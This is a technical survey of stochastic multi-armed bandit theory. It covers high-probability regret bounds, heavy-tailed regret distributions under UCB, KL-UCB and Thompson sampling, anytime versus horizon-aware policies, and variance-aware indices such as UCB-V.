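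2. Choose a very large n and let N = 4C ln n. In problem A, the policy has nearly always played arm 1 at most m = C ln N times by play N. This number is only of order ln ln n.
3. Each reward from arm 1 is at least a third as likely in problem B as in problem A. The policy therefore behaves in the same way in problem B with probability at least 3^(−m) (1 − C′/f(N)).
4. On these runs it has played arm 2 more than C ln n times by play N. In problem B this is already too many, since arm 2 is the worse arm.

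The factor 3^(−m) equals (4C ln n)^(−C ln 3), a power of 1/ln n, so the failure probability in problem B cannot shrink faster than every power of 1/ln n.

An anytime policy has to limit its exploration in the first N plays because the run might end at play N. A policy that is given n can first play arm 1 on the order of ln n times, even in problem A. Then m is also of order ln n, so 3^(−m) is a power of 1/n.

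The general theorem needs two problems that satisfy three conditions:

- Some arm has the same reward distribution in both.
- That arm is the best one in the first problem but not in the second.
- In the second problem, each of the other arms can produce rewards that are also plausible in the first.

The class of all distributions on [0, 1] contains many such pairs.

Salomon and Audibert also prove that, for policies that know n, the probability of playing a suboptimal arm more than C ln n/Δᵢ² times cannot shrink faster than every power of 1/n on this class. UCB-H achieves any given power with a suitable constant, although their abstract presents the 1/n guarantee as the best possible. They prove the limit only for the number of plays. They believe it generally extends to their form of realised regret but leave this unproved, because a bad arm may happen to give high rewards.

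*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes anytime policies as "surprisingly weaker" for high-probability bounds. UCB1 with the term √(ρ ln t/s) has a failure probability of order 1/(ln n)^(2ρ−1), which falls faster for larger ρ. With ρ = 2, ignoring constants, this is 0.13% after 10,000 plays and 0.04% after a million, while 1/n falls from 0.01% to 0.0001%. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 plays, however, Salomon and Audibert found only a slight gain from knowing n.

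### Problems where an anytime policy can match it

A policy that is given the mean μ* of the best arm can achieve the 1/n guarantee without being given n. In the example above, μ* is 1/2 in problem A and 3/4 in problem B, so it identifies the problem before any arm is played. In general, μ* does not identify which arm has this mean.

Salomon and Audibert's policy for this case, GCL*, plays each arm once and then always plays the arm with the smallest value of

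Tᵢ (μ* − μ̂ᵢ)²

An arm whose average is above μ* has a value of zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, an arm with mean μ* reaches a value of v after any fixed number of plays with probability at most exp(−2v). A large value is therefore evidence that the arm is not the best one. If the policy keeps playing a worse arm, that arm's value grows until it exceeds the best arm's value. The policy then returns to the best arm, even if the best arm's first rewards were poor.

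For every β > 0, the policy plays each suboptimal arm at most

1 + 2(β + 1) ln n/Δᵢ²

times, except with probability 2K/n^β. It uses neither n nor β. In the running example with n = 10,000 and β = 1, the pseudo-regret is at most 184 with a failure probability of 0.04%. The simulations also favour this policy: its expected regret was lower than that of UCB1 and UCB-H, even at their best values of ρ, in every comparison but one.

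The guarantee is also possible if the policy knows that it faces one of finitely many problems, no two of which meet the three conditions. For arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and means above a known positive number, an anytime policy can achieve the guarantee if there is a positive distance between the means an arm can have when it is best and those it can have when it is not. If that distance is zero, no anytime policy can keep the number of bad plays below a constant times ln n with such a small failure probability.

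### Schedules and restarts when n is unknown

A less ambitious goal is a guarantee that holds for every n with a fixed δ. As described above, a policy can achieve this by dividing δ among the intervals in proportion to a sequence with a finite sum, such as 1/t².

The sequence can depend on the arm's count s or on the total number of plays t. Replacing s with t makes the intervals wider, so they remain valid. The table compares both choices with the policy that is given n, for two arms with 1-sub-Gaussian rewards, a gap of 0.5 and δ = 1%.

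| Logarithm in the index | Needs n | Bound at n = 10,000 | Bound at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(2Kn/δ) | Yes | 244 | 317 |
| ln(2Ks(s + 1)/δ) | No | 301 | 301 |
| ln(2Kt(t + 1)/δ) | No | 391 | 538 |

The schedule based on s gives smaller bounds, but its expected regret can be linear in n, as with PAC-UCB. With t in the logarithm, the policy always returns to the best arm, as UCB1 does. By a union bound over the counts, the best arm's index is below its mean at play t with probability at most δ/(2K(t + 1)). Summing over t shows that such failures cause only order δ ln n bad plays on average. The expected regret is therefore logarithmic even though δ is fixed, but the bound on the good runs also grows like ln n.

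UCB1 uses a schedule without δ. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) analyses a version with the exploration term √(3 ln t/(2s)) and shows that the best arm's index is at or below its mean on at most π²/6 (about 1.64) plays on average. The failure probability allowed on play t shrinks like 1/t². This is enough to bound expected regret, but it gives no useful bound on the probability that the best arm's index is ever at or below its mean, because 1.64 is above 1.

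The doubling trick turns any policy that needs n in advance into an anytime policy. It runs the policy with a small horizon, and each time the horizon is reached, it discards the earlier rewards and restarts the policy with a larger one. If the original bound is proportional to √n and each horizon is twice the last, the total is at most about 3.4 times as large, since the bounds for the phases form a geometric series.

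Doubling the horizon works less well for logarithmic bounds. There are about log₂ n phases, each with logarithmic regret, so the total regret is of order (ln n)². Squaring the horizon repeatedly, through 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, keeps the total below 4 ln n times the original constant. At n = 10,000, the logarithms of the horizons add up to 63 with doubling and 21 with squaring, compared with 9.2 for a policy that knows n.

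A policy that restarts also needs a schedule for δ. It can use δ/(j(j + 1)) in phase j to keep the total error probability below δ. A policy that sets δ to 1 over the length of each phase is still subject to Salomon and Audibert's theorem. A phase somewhat longer than ln n can fail with a probability that is a power of 1/ln n, and the regret from this one failure may exceed the permitted multiple of ln n.

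### Lower bounds on the cost of a small δ

A policy can take δ as an input, or it can satisfy a bound for every δ at once. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that the second requirement forces a larger regret bound on the worst problem for each n. Their lower bounds are for arms with gaps of at most 1 and normally distributed rewards with variance 1.

The main theorem links the tail of the regret to its average. Suppose that a policy has expected regret of at most B√((K − 1)n) on every such problem. Then for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a problem on which, with probability at least δ,

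R̄ₙ ≥ (1/4) min{n, (1/B) √((K − 1)n) ln(1/(4δ))}

A smaller B therefore means a larger regret on the unlucky runs.

The proof starts with a problem in which arm 1 is better than the others by Δ. Because expected regret is limited, at least one other arm gets no more than (B/Δ)√(n/(K − 1)) plays on average. The second problem raises the mean of that arm by 2Δ, which makes it the best. For normal rewards, the total divergence between the two problems is 2Δ² times this number of plays, or at most 2BΔ√(n/(K − 1)). With a gap of

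Δ = (1/2) min{1, (1/B) √((K − 1)/n) ln(1/(4δ))}

the policy cannot tell the problems apart reliably enough, and on at least one of them it loses Δn/2 with probability at least δ.

Two corollaries give the cost of δ. The first applies to every policy, including one designed for a particular δ. If

nδ ≤ √(n(K − 1) ln(1/(4δ)))

then on some problem, with probability at least δ,

R̄ₙ ≥ (1/4) min{n, √((n(K − 1)/2) ln(1/(4δ)))}

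For two arms and n = 10,000, the condition allows any δ up to about 1.6%, which includes c = 1/2, 1 and 2. The lower bound is 32 at δ = 1% and 49 at δ = 0.01%. UCB policies that take δ as an input achieve the matching upper bound. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives it as order √(Kn ln(Kn/δ)), so the dependence on δ is again √ln(1/δ), with an additional ln(Kn) inside the root.

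The second corollary concerns a single policy that serves every δ. For any constant B and any power p below 1, no policy can satisfy

P(R̄ₙ ≥ B√((K − 1)n) (ln(1/δ))^p) < δ

for every n, every δ between 0 and 1 and every problem in the class. If one did, integrating the bound over δ would limit its expected regret to B√((K − 1)n). The main theorem would then give a regret proportional to ln(1/δ) with probability at least δ, which exceeds the supposed bound when δ is small and n is large.

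In regret bounds at the √n scale, a policy designed for one δ can have a factor of about √ln(1/δ), while a policy that serves every δ needs a factor of about ln(1/δ). With n = 10,000, these factors are 3.0 and 9.2 for δ = 1/n, and 4.3 and 18.4 for δ = 1/n².

The policy designed for one δ has higher expected regret instead. Suppose its regret stays below a constant times √((K − 1)n ln(1/δ)) with probability above 1 − δ on every problem. By the main theorem, B must then be at least of order √ln(1/δ), unless n is so small that this regret bound exceeds n/4. With δ = 1/n, the policy's worst-case expected regret is at least of order √((K − 1)n ln n). This is a factor of √ln n larger than the best rate for policies that only have to keep expected regret low.

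## Why policies tuned for expected regret have heavy tails

To keep expected regret of order log n on a fixed problem, a policy can play any arm that looks worse than the leader only about log n times. On rare runs, the best arm gives low rewards in those few plays, and the policy then plays a worse arm almost to the end. The probability of such a run shrinks only like a power of 1/n, and making it smaller takes more exploration on every run.

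### Two peaks in the distribution of regret

Audibert and colleagues found in 2007 that the pseudo-regret of a UCB policy can have a distribution with two peaks. One peak is of order log n, from runs on which the policy works as intended. The other is of order Δn, from runs on which the policy abandons the best arm.

For example, suppose that two arms have normal rewards with variance 1, the gap is 0.5 and n = 10,000. The policy plays the arm with the largest value of

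μ̂ᵢ + √(2 ln n/s)

where s is the number of times it has played that arm. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, quote a central limit theorem for policies of this kind. On typical runs, the pseudo-regret is approximately normal with mean (2/Δ) ln n and variance (8/Δ²) ln n. The low peak is therefore at about 37, with a standard deviation of 17.

The high peak is near 5,000. Let arm 1 be the best arm. The policy gives up on it if, after some number of plays s, its index falls below the mean of arm 2. Its average must then be more than Δ + √(2 ln n/s) too low. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens at a given s with probability at most

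exp(−(s/2)(Δ + √(2 ln n/s))²) = (1/n) exp(−Δ√(2s ln n) − sΔ²/2)

The bound is largest at s = 1, so the most likely reason for the policy to abandon the best arm is a very low first reward. In the example, this reward has to be at least 4.79 below its mean, which has probability 8 in 10 million. Summing the normal probabilities over all s gives at most 14 in 10 million. If the index used ln t instead of ln n, the policy would eventually return to the best arm, but not before play n on these runs.

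Audibert and colleagues proved an upper bound on the tail for UCB-V, a UCB policy that estimates the variance of each arm. If its exploration term contains ζ ln t for some ζ > 1, the probability that the pseudo-regret exceeds x falls roughly like x^(−ζ) or faster. The tail is exponentially small if even the lowest possible reward from the best arm is above the mean of the second-best arm, because the best arm's observed average then always stays above that mean. If the best arm can give rewards below that mean, the tail is only polynomial. They state that analogous results hold for UCB1.

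### A tail close to 1/x

Fan and Glynn determined the power for optimised policies, whose expected regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound. Their theorem covers rewards from a one-parameter exponential family, which consists of all the distributions obtained by reweighting one distribution by a factor exp(θx). Normal distributions with a known variance form such a family, as do distributions on 0 and 1. For many of these families, every optimised policy satisfies

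P(R̄ₙ > x) ≈ 1/x

on every problem with a unique best and second-best arm. The symbol ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that tends to 1 as n grows. The approximation holds uniformly for x between n^γ and a constant fraction of n, where γ can be any positive number below 1.

The upper bound in this result follows from Markov's inequality. If expected regret is of order ln n, the probability that regret exceeds x is at most of order (ln n)/x, and the factor ln n is negligible on a logarithmic scale. Fan and Glynn prove the matching lower bound. They call the regret distribution "truncated Cauchy" because its tail has the same shape as that of a Cauchy distribution, but regret cannot exceed nΔmax.

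The logarithmic scale hides factors that matter at realistic values of n. In the example above, the extra factor exp(−Δ√(2 ln n)) shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/n, so it doesn't affect the limit. But at n = 10,000 it helps make the probability of losing nearly 5,000 about one in a million instead of one in 5,000. Written as x^(−κ), this probability has κ of about 1.6, and κ is still about 1.4 after a million plays. It converges to 1 faster when the gap is small.

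### The proof for two arms

The proof uses a change of measure, which computes a probability on one problem from what happens on another. Let d(z, μ) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions in the family with means z and μ. In problem A, the arms have means μ₁ > μ₂. Problem B is the same except that arm 1 has a mean z below μ₂, so arm 2 is better.

1. In problem B, an optimised policy plays arm 1 about ln n/d(z, μ₂) times. This holds on nearly every run when n is large, as well as on average.
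2. Any particular run has different probabilities in A and B, and only the rewards from arm 1 contribute to the difference. On a typical run of B, each of these rewards multiplies the probability in A relative to B by about exp(−d(z, μ₁)).
3. Over all plays of arm 1, the factor is about exp(−d(z, μ₁) ln n/d(z, μ₂)), or n^(−d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂)).
4. On typical runs of B, the policy plays arm 2 almost all the time. In A, it therefore does the same with a probability of at least about this factor. Arm 2 is the worse arm in A, so the regret on these runs is close to nΔ.

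The mean z can be chosen freely, and a smaller ratio d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂) gives a stronger lower bound. For normal rewards the ratio is (μ₁ − z)²/(μ₂ − z)². With μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 0, it is 2.25 at z = −1, 1.21 at z = −5 and 1.02 at z = −50. The ratio approaches 1 as z decreases, so the probability is at least about 1/n.

This proves the result for x near n. For smaller x, Fan and Glynn apply the same argument to a run slightly longer than x. The policy plays arm 2 more than x times in this shorter run with probability about 1/x, and continuing to play cannot reduce that count. The last step works only for an anytime policy, since a policy whose choices depend on n might behave differently in the shorter run.

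Intuitively, the tail has this size because an optimised policy stops exploring arm 1 once the rewards provide about ln n units of evidence that its mean is below μ₂. Evidence of this strength is misleading with probability about exp(−ln n) = 1/n. To be misled less often, a policy would have to wait for stronger evidence, and so would play bad arms more often.

### Why bad luck on the best arm is the cause

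A policy can also incur large regret because a poor arm gives unusually high rewards, but this is much less likely, since the rewards must stay high for as long as the policy plays that arm. In the normal example, the average of 5,000 rewards from the worse arm is 0.5 too high with probability at most exp(−625), or about 10^−271. Unusually low rewards from the best arm need to last for only about ln n plays, because the policy then stops playing that arm and gets no new rewards to correct its estimate.

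Fan and Glynn prove that this is what happens on runs with large regret. Given that an optimised policy has played a worse arm more than x times, the average reward from that arm is close to its true mean with probability tending to 1. This holds for all x from slightly above ln n to a constant fraction of n. Earlier papers, including one by Audibert and colleagues, had described the scenario informally.

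With more than two arms, the second-best arm determines the regret tail. The third-best arm can take up most of the run only if the two better arms both look bad. Their rewards are independent, so the exponents add up to −2 for normal rewards. The exponent of the regret tail therefore depends only on the top two arms, although every worse arm contributes to expected regret.

### Discrimination equivalence

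The exponent is exactly −1 if the ratio in the proof can get arbitrarily close to 1. Fan and Glynn call a family of distributions discrimination equivalent if, for any two means μ₁ > μ₂ in the family,

inf d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂) = 1

where the infimum is over all means z below μ₂. The name refers to telling distributions apart. When z is extreme enough, data from the distribution with mean z are about equally easy to tell apart from data with mean μ₁ and from data with mean μ₂.

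| Family of rewards | Infimum of the ratio | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with known variance | 1 | −1 |
| Uniform on [0, 1], reweighted | 1 | −1 |
| 0 or 1 | ln(1 − μ₁)/ln(1 − μ₂) | −1.79 for means 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Exponential on the negative numbers | μ₂/μ₁ | −2 for means −1 and −2 |

Normal rewards can be arbitrarily low, but when rewards are 0 or 1, the worst possible luck is a string of zeros. If the means are 0.6 and 0.4 and n = 10,000, it takes about 18 zeros in a row from the better arm for KL-UCB to abandon it for the rest of the run. This has probability 0.4^18, or about 7 in 100 million. If the arm's mean were 0.4, the same 18 zeros would have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, which is low enough for KL-UCB to stop playing the arm.

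In general, a family whose rewards have a lowest value is discrimination equivalent if and only if that value has probability zero. A family whose rewards have no lower limit is discrimination equivalent if very low rewards are rarer than under any exponential distribution.

For families that are not discrimination equivalent, the general theorem only limits how light the tail of an optimised policy can be. Fan and Glynn show that KL-UCB reaches this limit. Its tail is therefore lighter for rewards of 0 or 1 than for normal rewards, but this advantage shrinks toward zero as the means of the two best arms get closer. With means of 0.505 and 0.495, the tail exponent is −1.03.

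### The variance and higher moments of regret

Low expected regret does not control the variance, because the tail is heavy. Fan and Glynn prove that, under discrimination equivalence, the average of T₂(n)^(1+η) grows at least as fast as n^η′ for every η > 0 and η′ < η, where T₂(n) is the number of plays of the second-best arm. For η = 1, the average squared regret grows almost as fast as n, whereas it would grow only like (ln n)² if the tail were as light as the central limit theorem suggests.

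In the normal example, the low peak has a variance of 295 at n = 10,000. Runs near the high peak add only about 20 to 34 because they are rare. After a million plays, the low peak has a variance of 442. The probability of abandoning the best arm has fallen to between 4 and 7 in a billion, but each such run has a regret of nearly 500,000, so these runs add more than 1,000 to the variance. A simulation with a few thousand runs would almost certainly miss them and give a standard deviation of about 21, when the true value is around 40 or more.

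### Lighter tails through more exploration

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to demand more evidence before the policy gives up on an arm. They divide the divergence in KL-UCB by 1 + b, where b > 0 is chosen by the user. The policy then needs (1 + b) ln n units of evidence instead of ln n. For normal rewards with variance 1, the exploration term becomes

√(2(1 + b) ln t/s)

The tail exponent is then −(1 + b) or below on every problem in the family. The version for normal rewards gives the same guarantee for all sub-Gaussian rewards with the same σ, and the version for rewards of 0 or 1 gives it for all rewards between 0 and 1. Extra exploration also gives some protection if the user has underestimated the variance of the rewards.

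Expected regret rises to 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins value, or from about 37 to about 74 in the normal example with b = 1. In return, the policy now abandons the best arm only if the first reward from it is at least 6.57 below the arm's mean, and the probability of this falls from 8 in 10 million to 2.5 in 100 billion.

No policy can get an equally light tail with less expected regret. Fan and Glynn prove that if the tail exponent is −(1 + b) or below on every problem in a class, expected regret must be at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins value in the limit. Setting b = 0 gives the Lai–Robbins bound. A policy that explored less than an optimised one would have a tail heavier than 1/x on some problems, so its expected regret there would grow like a power of n.

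Audibert and colleagues had already shown that more exploration improves their upper bound on the tail, and suggested exploring more when risk matters. The upper bound could not establish the trade-off, because the true tail might have been light even without more exploration. Fan and Glynn's lower bounds rule this out.

Fan and Glynn use simulations to test whether the predicted exponents are visible in runs of realistic length. All the simulations use two arms and versions of KL-UCB. For most of them, they plot ln P(T₂(n) > x)/ln x for x between 5% and 95% of n.

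| Rewards | n | Exploration | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, means 0.1 and 0, variance 1 | 7,000 | b = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | −1, −1.25, −1.5, −1.75 |
| 0 or 1, means 0.475 and 0.4 | 10,000 | b = 0 | −1.26 |
| 0 or 1, means 0.5 and 0.4 | 5,000 | b = 0 | −1.36 |
| 0 or 1, means 0.525 and 0.4 | 3,400 | b = 0 | −1.46 |

The curves approach the predicted values in every case, but the agreement is on a logarithmic scale, where even sizeable errors look small. At x = 6,650, for example, a difference of 0.1 in the exponent changes the probability by a factor of 2.4. The small gaps also improve the agreement, since the exponent converges more slowly when the gap is large.

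Another set of simulations drops the assumption that rewards are independent. Each reward has correlation r with the previous reward from the same arm, while the means and variances still match the policy's assumptions. Low rewards then tend to follow low rewards. Fan and Glynn prove that the exponent for KL-UCB is at least −(1 − r)/(1 + r), and their simulations suggest that it equals this value. At r = 0.45 this value is −0.38, which makes expected regret grow like a power of n. Choosing 1 + b = 1.1(1 + r)/(1 − r) should bring the exponent back to −1.1. In runs of 10,000 plays with r between 0 and 0.45, the simulated exponents are slightly below −1.1, although there is no proof of an upper bound for this case.

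### Beyond one-parameter families

In many applications the user knows only that rewards lie in some range. Panda and Agrawal study a generalisation of KL-UCB that is optimised for such broader classes of reward distributions. It compares the observed rewards with every distribution in the class, instead of with one distribution for each mean. Their results cover bounded rewards and also rewards with a known bound on the mean of |X|^(1+ε) for some ε > 0. The latter class includes some heavy-tailed distributions.

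They prove that the probability of playing the i-th best arm more than x times has an exponent of at most −(i − 1), for x from slightly above ln n to a constant fraction of n. For the second-best arm, this gives an exponent of at most −1, which already follows from Markov's inequality and logarithmic expected regret when x is at least a power of n. The result is new for smaller values of x and for the third-best and lower arms.

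The upper bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound if the class is discrimination equivalent, but Panda and Agrawal show that neither of their two main example classes is. For rewards between 0 and 1, two arms that pay only 0 or 1 prove this. Any distribution z that also puts weight on values strictly between 0 and 1 has infinite divergence from these arms, so only distributions on 0 and 1 matter, and for those the ratio stays above 1. The true tail in these classes may therefore be lighter than the upper bound.

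They close this gap for rewards that take values in a known finite set, such as ratings from one to five stars. Their upper bound then equals the lower bound, so the exact exponent is known even though this class is not discrimination equivalent.

### Exponentially light tails

Fan and Glynn's remedy changes the exponent of the tail, but the tail still decays only polynomially. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, ask when a policy can make it decay much faster. They call a policy light-tailed if, for every c > 0, there are positive C and β such that the probability of regret above cn on the worst problem is at most of order exp(−Cn^β).

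They prove that no consistent policy is light-tailed. The reason is the same change of measure as before, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues later put it into a general form for two arms with normal rewards. Let A be a problem in which arm 2 is best, and let B be the same problem with arm 2 made worse than arm 1. For large n and any x below a fixed fraction of the maximum regret in A,

P_A(R̄ₙ > x) ≥ exp(−C E_B[R̄ₙ])

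where C depends on the two problems. Low expected regret in B means few plays of arm 2, so the policy has little chance to notice that it is really in A. If expected regret in B is of order ln n, the right-hand side is a power of 1/n. If it grows more slowly than every power of n, the right-hand side cannot shrink as fast as exp(−n^β) for any β > 0.

A policy can be light-tailed if it gives up consistency and aims only for a worst-case expected regret of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. The 2022 paper achieves this by replacing the usual exploration term √(η ln n/s), for rewards with σ = 1, by

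√(ηn ln n)/s

The new term is √(n/s) times larger, so the policy explores far more at the beginning. It also shrinks faster as s grows, so exploration declines later in the run.

To see why this works, take successive elimination with two arms, and let it drop an arm once its average is below the other's by more than twice the exploration term. To drop the best arm after s plays of each, the difference between the averages has to be wrong by more than the exploration term and also by more than the gap. Ignoring constants, these errors have probabilities of at most exp(−n ln n/s) and exp(−sΔ²). The first is tiny when s is small and the second when s is large. Whatever s is, the smaller of the two is at most

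exp(−Δ√(n ln n))

With the usual exploration term, the first probability would be a power of 1/n for every s, and the second is not small when s is small.

A regret of x requires a gap of at least x/n, so the probability of a regret above x is roughly exp(−x/√n) once x is well above √n. The paper proves that no policy with worst-case expected regret of order √n, up to smaller factors, can have a tail that shrinks faster. With K arms and a small change to the exploration term, the exponent becomes −x/√(Kn).

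The same policy also gives a high-probability bound for every δ at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most of order

√(Kn) ln(n/δ)/√(ln n)

This bound has the same dependence on δ as Lattimore and Szepesvári's lower bound for policies whose worst-case expected regret is of order √(Kn ln n). It partly answers a question in their textbook about whether one policy can achieve √(Kn) ln(1/δ) for all δ.

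The drawback is high regret on easy problems. In the normal example with a gap of 0.5, n = 10,000 and η = 4, the value needed for the theorem on expected regret, the exploration term is 607/s. If each arm's average equals its true mean, successive elimination drops the worse arm after 2,428 plays of each, at a regret of 1,214. A UCB policy with the same term plays the worse arm about 1,070 times and has a regret of 534. The optimised policy has a typical regret of 37. Avoiding an event with a probability of about one in a million would thus add about 500 or more to the regret of every run. This could be justified only if the event had consequences much more severe than the lost rewards, or if there were a serious risk that the assumptions behind the optimised policy are wrong.

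### Choosing between the extremes, with and without n

Some policies fall between these extremes. In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, Simchi-Levi and colleagues consider policies with expected regret of order n^α on the worst problem and n^β on each fixed problem, ignoring logarithms, where α is at least 1/2 and β is between 0 and α. They find the lightest possible tail for each pair of α and β and construct policies that achieve it.

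With α = β = 1/2, the tail has the form P(R̄ₙ > x) ≈ exp(−y). The table gives y for x well above √n, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Policy that uses n | Anytime policy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst problem for each n | x/√n | x/√n |
| Any fixed problem | √n | √x |

For n = 10,000 and x = 1,000, y is 10 in the top row. On a fixed problem, y is 100 for a policy that uses n and 32 for an anytime policy.

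On a fixed problem, a policy that knows n can begin by playing each arm about √n times. Any large regret then requires the best arm to perform badly throughout these plays, so regrets of 1,000 and 5,000 both have probability about exp(−√n). An anytime policy cannot explore this much at the start. By the time its regret could reach x, it has explored a bad-looking arm only about √x times, so the best arm needs to perform badly for only about √x plays to cause that regret.

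On the worst problem, knowing the horizon n in advance makes no difference. A regret of x is most likely when the gap is of order x/n, and with a gap that small, the policy must choose the wrong arm for most of the run to accumulate that much regret. By then, the anytime policy has explored about as much as one given n at the start.

Consistent policies correspond to β = 0, which leaves only the logarithmic factors in y. The tail is therefore a power of 1/n if the policy uses n and a power of 1/x if it does not. When x is of order ln n, a power of 1/x is only a power of 1/ln n. This agrees with the result that anytime policies cannot in general keep regret near ln n with failure probability 1/n.

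When β is small, its advantage appears slowly as n grows. With β = 1/4, y is of order n^(1/4) on a fixed problem, compared with the ln n that gives an optimised policy its power-law tail. At n = 10,000, n^(1/4) is 10 and ln n is 9.2. After a million plays, they are 32 and 14.

### Why high-probability bounds still hold

These heavy tails are consistent with the high-probability bounds for UCB policies. For two arms with a gap of 0.5, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, one such bound keeps the pseudo-regret at or below 244 on at least 99% of runs. The heavy tail lies in the remaining 1%, where the bound does not limit regret. A one-in-a-million probability of regret near 5,000 is far below that 1%.

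These UCB policies take δ as an input, so each δ gives a different policy. The bound depends on δ only through ln(1/δ), which would imply an exponentially light tail if a single policy satisfied the bound for every δ. With δ = n^(−c), the failure probability is at most a power of 1/n, which is consistent with the lower bounds on the tail.

If δ is exponentially small, the policy is no longer consistent. With δ = exp(−√n), the logarithm in the index is of order √n, and so is the regret on a fixed problem. In the example with a gap of 0.5, the bound rises from 317 at δ = 1/n to about 1,770. On the worst problem, the bound is of order n^(3/4), while the light-tailed policy's bound is of order √n up to logarithms. Adjusting δ in a standard UCB policy is therefore an inefficient way to obtain an exponentially small failure probability.

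Fixing δ can even make the far tail of the regret distribution heavier. Under PAC-UCB, for example, the probability of permanently abandoning the best arm need not shrink as n grows.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is the main alternative to UCB policies. It keeps a posterior distribution for the mean of each arm, draws one value from each and plays the arm with the highest draw. This randomness does not prevent heavy tails. Thompson sampling is optimised for one-parameter exponential families, so Fan and Glynn's theorem applies to it. The versions with normal priors or with the usual priors for rewards of 0 or 1 have logarithmic expected regret on each fixed problem, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues conclude that their worst-case tails are polynomial too. Panda and Agrawal leave open how the tails of Thompson sampling behave outside these families.

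A simple way to make Thompson sampling explore more is to give each observation less weight. *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (2023) does this by raising the likelihood of the data to a power below 1. In simulations where the prior favours the best arm, lowering the power reduced the 95th percentile of the regret from 59.2 to 41.2, while the mean stayed between 21.7 and 22.6. The mean barely changed because the prior was right. Without a trustworthy prior, the paper recommends a power near 1 for users who care about the average, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for those who care more about the tail. Powers of 0.1 or less raised the mean further without improving the tail.

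For normal rewards, raising the likelihood to the power 1/(1 + b) has the same effect as overstating the variance by a factor of 1 + b, so this method is closely related to Fan and Glynn's remedy. Their results for Thompson sampling with a misjudged variance then give a tail exponent of −(1 + b), or −2 for a power of 0.5. The 95th percentile in the simulations is not far enough into the tail to test this prediction.

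*On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) studies a problem where the arms share information. The learner searches for the maximum of an unknown function, which it models as a random smooth curve called a Gaussian process. The paper proves that ordinary Thompson sampling cannot in general have a regret bound proportional to ln(1/δ) in this setting. The best earlier bound that grows more slowly than n was proportional to 1/δ. The paper reduces this factor to 1/√δ by bounding the expected squared regret and applying Markov's inequality to it.

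Feel-good Thompson sampling does better. It changes the posterior to favour models that predict high rewards, which makes the policy more optimistic. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) proves that, with a suitable prior and tuning, its regret in linear bandits with d features is of order d√n up to logarithmic factors, with only logarithmic dependence on 1/δ. If a single tuning achieved this bound for every δ, the policy would be light-tailed and therefore could not be consistent.

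## Rewards with high, unknown or infinite variance

The policies described so far require some measure of how noisy the rewards are, such as their range or a value of σ for which they are σ-sub-Gaussian, to set the width of the confidence intervals. If this value is too high, the policy explores more than necessary, and if it is too low, the policy may stop playing the best arm too soon. Some reward distributions are not σ-sub-Gaussian for any σ.

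### Reward noise and the spread of regret

The spread of the regret depends on the policy as well as on the noise in the rewards. A policy that alternates between two arms has a pseudo-regret of nΔ/2 on every run, however noisy the rewards are. The pseudo-regret of the slot-machine player who commits after five plays of each machine varies widely, even though rewards of 0 or 1 have a variance of at most 0.25.

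In a UCB policy, reward noise affects pseudo-regret through the width of the confidence intervals, which is σ√(2L/s) after s plays. The policy keeps returning to a worse arm until this width is comparable to the gap Δ, which takes a number of plays proportional to σ²/Δ².

Suppose two arms have normal rewards with means 0.5 apart, the horizon is n = 10,000, and the policy knows the variance. Raising the variance from 1 to 4 raises the typical pseudo-regret from 37 to 147 and its standard deviation from 17 to 69. The standard deviation of the noise that realised regret adds is proportional to σ rather than σ², so it only doubles, from 100 to 200.

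### Bounded rewards with a small variance

For rewards between 0 and b, UCB1 uses the exploration term b√(2 ln t/s). It therefore explores an arm whose rewards nearly always lie between 4 and 6 as much as one that pays either 0 or 10. UCB-V, which Audibert and colleagues introduced together with PAC-UCB, uses the observed variance instead. Its index has the same form as that of PAC-UCB, but the exploration function depends on t instead of s:

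μ̂ₛ + √(2Vₛ ζ ln t/s) + 3cbζ ln t/s

Here Vₛ is again the observed variance, and the user chooses the constants ζ and c.

The index comes from a confidence interval that Audibert and colleagues proved for this purpose. For any fixed s and any x > 0, with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−x),

|μ̂ₛ − μ| ≤ √(2Vₛx/s) + 3bx/s

The last term is necessary because the observed variance can be much too low. If an arm's reward is 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, its first ten rewards are all zero in 90% of runs. The observed average and variance are then both zero, although the mean is 0.1. The last term keeps the index positive in such cases, and it shrinks faster than the square-root term as s grows. If ζ is below 1 or cζ is below 1/6, expected regret grows like a power of n on some problems.

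With c = 1 and ζ = 1.2, the expected regret of UCB-V satisfies

Rₙ ≤ 10 Σ (σᵢ²/Δᵢ + 2b) ln n

where σᵢ² is the variance of worse arm i. The corresponding bound for UCB1 is 8 Σ (b²/Δᵢ) ln n plus a constant. For two arms with range 10, variance 1 and gap 0.5, these bounds are 220 ln n and 1,600 ln n. At n = 10,000 they equal about 2,030 and 14,700, although no policy can have a pseudo-regret above 5,000. The UCB-V bound falls below the maximum after about 3,600 plays, and the UCB1 bound after about 33,000.

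The range accounts for 200 of the 220, so a variance much smaller than 1 would hardly improve the bound. Audibert and colleagues state that some dependence on b is unavoidable, and that UCB1's actual expected regret grows like b². UCB1 has the smaller bound only if the gap exceeds a threshold between 27% and 40% of the range, depending on the variance.

The variance of the best arm does not appear in the bound because the policy plays this arm so often that its confidence interval becomes narrow anyway. Auer and colleagues had already tested UCB1-Tuned, a policy that uses the observed variance. It beat their other policies in nearly every experiment, but they did not prove a regret bound for it.

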